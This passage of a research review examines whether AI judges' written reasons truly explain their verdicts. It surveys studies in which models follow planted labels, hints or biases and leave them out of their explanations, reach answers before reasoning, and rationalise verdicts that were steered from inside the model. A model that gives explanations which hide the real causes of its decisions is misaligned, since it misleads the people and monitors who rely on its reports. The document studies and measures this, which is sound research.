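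Models still have to interpret the feedback they get. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own failed runs for a finding. Results were easier to interpret in TasteVal, because every submission received a score on a validation set. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. By contrast, a proposal about the risks of future AI systems may produce no clear result for years.

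The comparison between the two benchmarks is also indirect, because they use different models, problems and standards. Almost every reasoning model in TasteVal ran at its highest setting, so the study can't show what longer reasoning contributed. Part of Opus 5.5's lead may come from interpreting results well rather than from choosing good experiments. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency with computing has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months.

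A direct test would give the same model the same problem under two conditions. In the first, it would see the result of each experiment before planning the next. In the second, it would plan every experiment in advance, with no limit on reasoning, and see no results until the end. The model would also predict which of its planned experiments would work best. If longer reasoning improved those predictions, it would be improving the model's judgment without feedback from experiments.

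## Whether an AI judge's stated reasons explain its verdict

AI judges usually explain their verdicts. The fourth test of correction checks whether the stated reasons caused the verdict by changing one feature of a text, keeping the rest the same and comparing the change in score with the reasons the judge gives. Nisbett and Wilson used the same method when they cut the description of the messy crib from Updike's novel.

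### Degrading famous passages

*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) applied this method to literary prose. DeepSeek R1 first rated 30 texts and sorted them into six tiers. The texts ranged from the openings of novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf down to posts on anonymous forums. The model's tier matched Moëll's for 24 of them. Its reasoning focused on craft, depth and voice, and often cited precise vocabulary as a strength.

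Moëll then rewrote five passages, by Morrison, Woolf, Gabriel García Márquez, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. One version of each replaced unusual words with common ones, so that Morrison's "spiteful" became "mean". Others broke up complex sentences or removed the author's distinctive voice. R1 rated every version in five separate runs, and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, rated each once. The table shows the average drop in rating on a ten-point scale.

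| Feature degraded | Loss, DeepSeek R1 | Loss, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All five | 5.64 | 3.80 |

R1's praise for vocabulary looks like a poor guide to its scores. Its emphasis on craft is a better guide, if craft means sentence structure, as Moëll assumes. The importance of voice depended on the author. Removing it lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4.

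However, the rewrites change the text by different amounts, so the losses are hard to compare. In the weighting model, degrading a feature lowers the score by the feature's weight times the change in that feature. If swapping a few words lowers vocabulary by 1 point and breaking up every sentence lowers structure by 7, a weight of 0.4 on both would produce losses of 0.4 and 2.8, almost exactly what Moëll found. The rewrites also change more than the feature they are meant to degrade. The printed example of simpler vocabulary drops the children from Morrison's sentence, and the example of a generic voice adds "malevolent presence". The comparison would be fairer if readers rated how much each rewrite changed each feature.

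Fame may also have affected the scores. R1 named the author or the work for six of the 30 texts, all in the top two tiers. The four literary openings it recognised averaged 9.5, while the one it didn't, by James Baldwin, scored 8. To test this, Moëll wrote imitations of the five literary authors, which averaged 7.8 over five runs, compared with 9.3 for the originals. But the imitations were probably worse than the originals, so the gap may have little to do with fame. Recognition could also explain why vocabulary seemed unimportant, since Morrison's opening is still easy to identify after a few words change.

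R1's reasoning was 25% longer when it chose the wrong tier. Moëll compares this with Wilson and Schooler's finding that deliberation can impair taste. But R1 made only six errors, and a text that is hard to classify would produce both longer reasoning and mistakes. One person wrote all the rewritten passages, and the study had no human ratings of them.

### Planted labels

Experimenters can also plant an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their written reasoning. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that models trained to reason seldom mentioned a hint, even when it had clearly influenced the answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives Claude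 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 as examples. These tests usually involve multiple-choice questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about taste.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) also tested verdicts on fiction. Six AI judges compared 100 pairs of stories and 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. The researchers gave the texts invented labels, saying for example that one author was educated and the other uneducated, or that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' choices followed them. These are the results for stories.

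| Judge | Shift towards "2025", points | Explanations mentioning the date, % | Shift towards "educated", points | Explanations mentioning education, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

A shift of 74 points means that at least 74 of Qwen3-235B's 100 verdicts changed when the labels did. Education was mentioned in 26 of its 200 explanations (13%), so in at least 48 of those 74 cases, neither explanation mentioned it.

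On factual answers, the same judge mentioned education 76% of the time. Perhaps an author's education is easier to defend as a reason to trust an explanation of how magnets work than as a reason to prefer a story. Across all labels and judges, the average shift was 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, while judges mentioned the label in 2% of their explanations for stories and 10% for factual answers.

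A judge can also mention a label that didn't affect its verdict. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint in order to reject it. *Lie to Me* (2026) addresses this by looking only at answers that changed to match the hint, and asking three AI judges whether the reasoning shows that the hint influenced the answer. Such judges also make mistakes; the two tested in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* agreed with human annotators 80% and 87% of the time.

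Marioriyad and colleagues asked for each choice before the reason for it, so the reasons can't have caused the choices. The results also don't show whether a judge that reasoned first would have been more candid.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning that seven models gave for decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. An automated program added or removed one attribute at a time and counted the decisions that flipped. It reported a hidden bias only if the flips were significantly one-sided and the model cited the attribute in at most 30% of those cases. In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the grounds that the debt-to-income ratio was too high, but approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same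 ratio.

Across 2,500 applications, Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. But an effect of this size leaves most decisions unchanged, so the financial reasons may well be the real ones for a typical application. The models also cited many of the attributes the program suggested, which ruled those out as hidden biases.

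Asking a judge to consider explicit criteria may not stop length from swaying its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had five small judges compare summaries with nearly the same content, then padded one summary with redundant text. The padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary when the judges answered directly, and 9% to 14% when the prompt told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The padding moved at most 2% when the judges first had to write notes supported by quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

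Having judges write the evidence before the verdict is a promising remedy. Judges that did so called 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs a tie, which is correct for those pairs but doesn't show that the judges would recognise a real difference in quality. The printed prompt for the criteria condition also puts the verdict before the explanation, so it is unclear how much the judges in that condition reasoned before deciding.

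### Three ways that reasons and verdicts can be related

Suppose an AI judge writes a page of reasoning, chooses story A and gives its surprising ending as the reason. The judge may have settled on A before the reasoning began. The reasoning may have changed the verdict because of something the judge doesn't mention, such as A's length. Or the judge may have chosen A for its ending, as stated.

Two experiments can help distinguish these possibilities. In one, the judge gives a verdict with no reasoning, or with its reasoning cut short. In the other, researchers edit the reasoning partway through, for example by replacing praise for the ending with a complaint that it was predictable, and let the judge continue.

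| What happened | Verdict without reasoning | Verdict after reversing the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decided before reasoning | Same | Same |
| Reasoning changed the verdict for an unstated cause | Different | Same |
| The stated reason caused the verdict | Different | Reversed |

An AI judge can explain its verdict accurately even if it decided before reasoning. If a story's ending determined the verdict on a first reading, and the judge later cites the ending as its reason, the explanation is correct. Rewriting the ending would confirm this, so the judge would pass the fourth test even though its reasoning had no effect on the verdict and therefore corrected nothing.

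### Verdicts that form before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to read a model's answer before it wrote any reasoning. Five small models answered yes-or-no questions in four areas, including whether a piece of social behaviour is acceptable. The researchers recorded the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally, at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and for those it answered "no", and took the difference:

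$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

For a new question with activations $x$, the prediction depends on how closely $x$ points in the direction of $w$:

$$s = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A good predictor gives a higher $s$ to a question the model will answer "yes" than to one it will answer "no". This happened for more than 99% of such pairs on social behaviour in every model, and for 69% to 88% on logical deduction. Reasoning improved accuracy in logic by as much as 24 percentage points, but changed accuracy on social behaviour by less than 3 points in either direction.

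Prediction alone doesn't prove that a model has decided. A question about insulting a friend contains obvious signs of the answer, which the predictor may have detected. The researchers therefore pushed the activations along $w$ while the models were reasoning. This often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction did. In one case, the model supported its new answer by stating that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. However, pushing the activations rarely changed the answer in a reasoning model that the researchers also tested.

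When the team replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, all five models kept at least 80% of their answers about social behaviour. Misleading reasoning changed answers more often. On questions about anachronisms, it changed more than half of every model's answers, although removing the reasoning changed few. A model can therefore reach an answer without the reasoning and still change it when given a bad argument, so editing a judge's reasoning may overstate how much the original reasoning mattered.

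Studies of larger reasoning models have used questions with right answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS often settled on an answer to easy recall questions long before their reasoning revealed it. Stopping the reasoning once the answer seemed settled cut token use by up to 80% on those questions and 30% on graduate-level science, with similar accuracy. Written changes of mind appeared almost entirely in responses where the model's internal prediction also shifted a lot, so they were probably genuine.

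*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) likewise found that up to 87% of reasoning tokens came after the answer had settled, but there the timing depended more on model family than on task difficulty. The strength of a model's initial belief may matter too. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly when that belief was strong.

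Comparing an AI judge's verdicts with thinking on and off is a rough version of the first experiment. Thinking changed 26.5% of the largest Qwen3 judge's verdicts on RewardBench's trick questions but only 4.5% on everyday chat, where the judge mostly reached the verdict it would have given with thinking off.

Experimenters can't get the same information from the probabilities a judge assigns to its final verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that a judge that reasons first has already committed to a verdict in its written reasoning, and the final verdict only repeats it. So experimenters have to ask for the verdict earlier.

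### Moral verdicts before and after deliberation

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* asked five models for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios and for the ethical theory behind each verdict. Turning thinking on changed 1% to 9% of the verdicts and 9% to 19% of the theories. Reasoning may therefore revise the justification more often than the verdict, but much of that difference could be noise. When the researchers repeated the same question in the same mode, the theory varied on 4 to 22 scenarios and the verdict on up to 7. The models also had six theories to choose from and only two verdicts.

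On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed with thinking turned off, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking turned on. Some of that rise would occur by chance, because the researchers selected scenarios where the models had disagreed. It also isn't clear that greater agreement meant better judgments, because there was no reference standard.

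*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) has better evidence that the content of reasoning can change a choice. It tested two models whose actions departed from their own moral judgments. Asking them to think about what was at stake moved their actions back towards those judgments more than a non-moral task of the same length did, so extra computation alone can't explain the effect. In one of the models, OLMo-3, just naming the moral norm produced about a third of the effect (uncertainty range 18% to 64%). The experiment compared actions with the model's own judgments, so it shows greater consistency but not whether those judgments were right.

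Social pressure can also influence the reasoning itself. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested prompts that nudged models towards an answer by citing an authority or a majority. On factual questions, the reasoning sometimes reached the right conclusion but the final answer followed the nudge (27% of the cases examined for authority and 42% for majorities). On moral questions, this happened in only 16% of cases. In 82%, the nudge had already influenced the reasoning, so a reader would find no correct conclusion there. A simple prompt made nine models follow bad moral nudges less often (16.3% instead of 37.1%), but they also followed good ones less often (17.2% instead of 36.8%).

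### Political identities and motivated reasoning

Experimenters can also influence a model's verdicts by giving it a political identity. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to respond to messages as a neutral social media user or as one with left-wing or right-wing views. As neutral users, they generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. Partisan identities made their endorsements more polarised, especially for those messages. This doesn't prove that biased reasoning caused the change, because a model playing a partisan may just be imitating the answer a partisan would give.

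Kahan and colleagues' experiment on gun control suggests a better test. A model with a political identity could interpret the same table of results with thinking off and on, once when the correct answer suits its side and once when it doesn't. In both cases, the table seems at first to support the wrong answer. If thinking improved accuracy mainly when the correct answer suited the model's side, that would fit Kahan and colleagues' explanation that people check the numbers only when they dislike their first impression.

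In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a simpler kind of motivated reasoning, where a model follows a hint on a multiple-choice question and then justifies its answer without mentioning the hint. The model's activations before it began reasoning predicted this as well as an AI monitor that read all the reasoning, and its activations afterwards did better than the monitor. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could also often detect models' decisions about whether to use a tool before the models reasoned. When the researchers intervened inside the models to change those decisions, the models often justified the new choice in their reasoning.

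### Recovering a judge's weights from its choices

Rewriting texts one feature at a time is slow. A faster approach is to infer a judge's priorities from thousands of its choices, as Cao and colleagues did in *JudgeProfile*. If $d_k$ records which of two responses the judge thinks has more of attribute $k$, they modelled the probability that it prefers response A as

$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big),$$

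where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and $b$ allows for a general preference for A. The fitted weights $w_k$ predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. They were very similar when the researchers fitted them to different halves of one judge's choices, but differed considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

If that judge's explanations mostly cited correctness, they would be misleading. Comparing the fitted weights with the attributes a judge cites could test thousands of explanations at once. Because the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation, the comparison would show which explanations fit the judge's choices, but not when the judge made those choices.

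Even a correct list of attributes may not explain a verdict. When two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and disagreed on none, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Telling a judge what to value doesn't reliably set its weights either. When a rubric named the six most useful attributes, Qwen3.5-4B's choices became more accurate, but its fitted weights moved further from the target. A judge may therefore cite every criterion in a rubric without giving each one the intended weight.

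### Human raters' stated priorities

People who rate AI responses show a similar gap. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people who first stated how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. The survey hadn't asked about length, but length was the strongest predictor of ratings among responses to the same prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

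The researchers first measured the seven qualities with simple features of the text that were associated with people's perceptions of them, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. People who said they valued a quality gave the matching feature hardly any extra weight, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality.

The reasons people gave for particular choices also closely matched how factual or helpful they had found the response, and had little to do with its measured features. Longer responses seemed more factual to people, so someone who chose a long answer "because it was factual" could be describing their impression honestly without realising that length had contributed to it. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't vary length experimentally and longer answers may really contain more facts. People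 also reported their impressions and reasons at the same time, in similar words, which may have made the two match more closely.

R1's praise for precise vocabulary may be a similar case. Well-built sentences could make the words in them seem well chosen. The praise would then describe R1's impression of the passage but not the sentence structure that produced it.

Specific requests were more informative about people's later ratings than general priorities were. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. AI judges might also explain themselves more accurately if asked about something specific, such as whether a story would have scored higher at half the length. Experimenters could check the answer by cutting the story and having the judge score it again.
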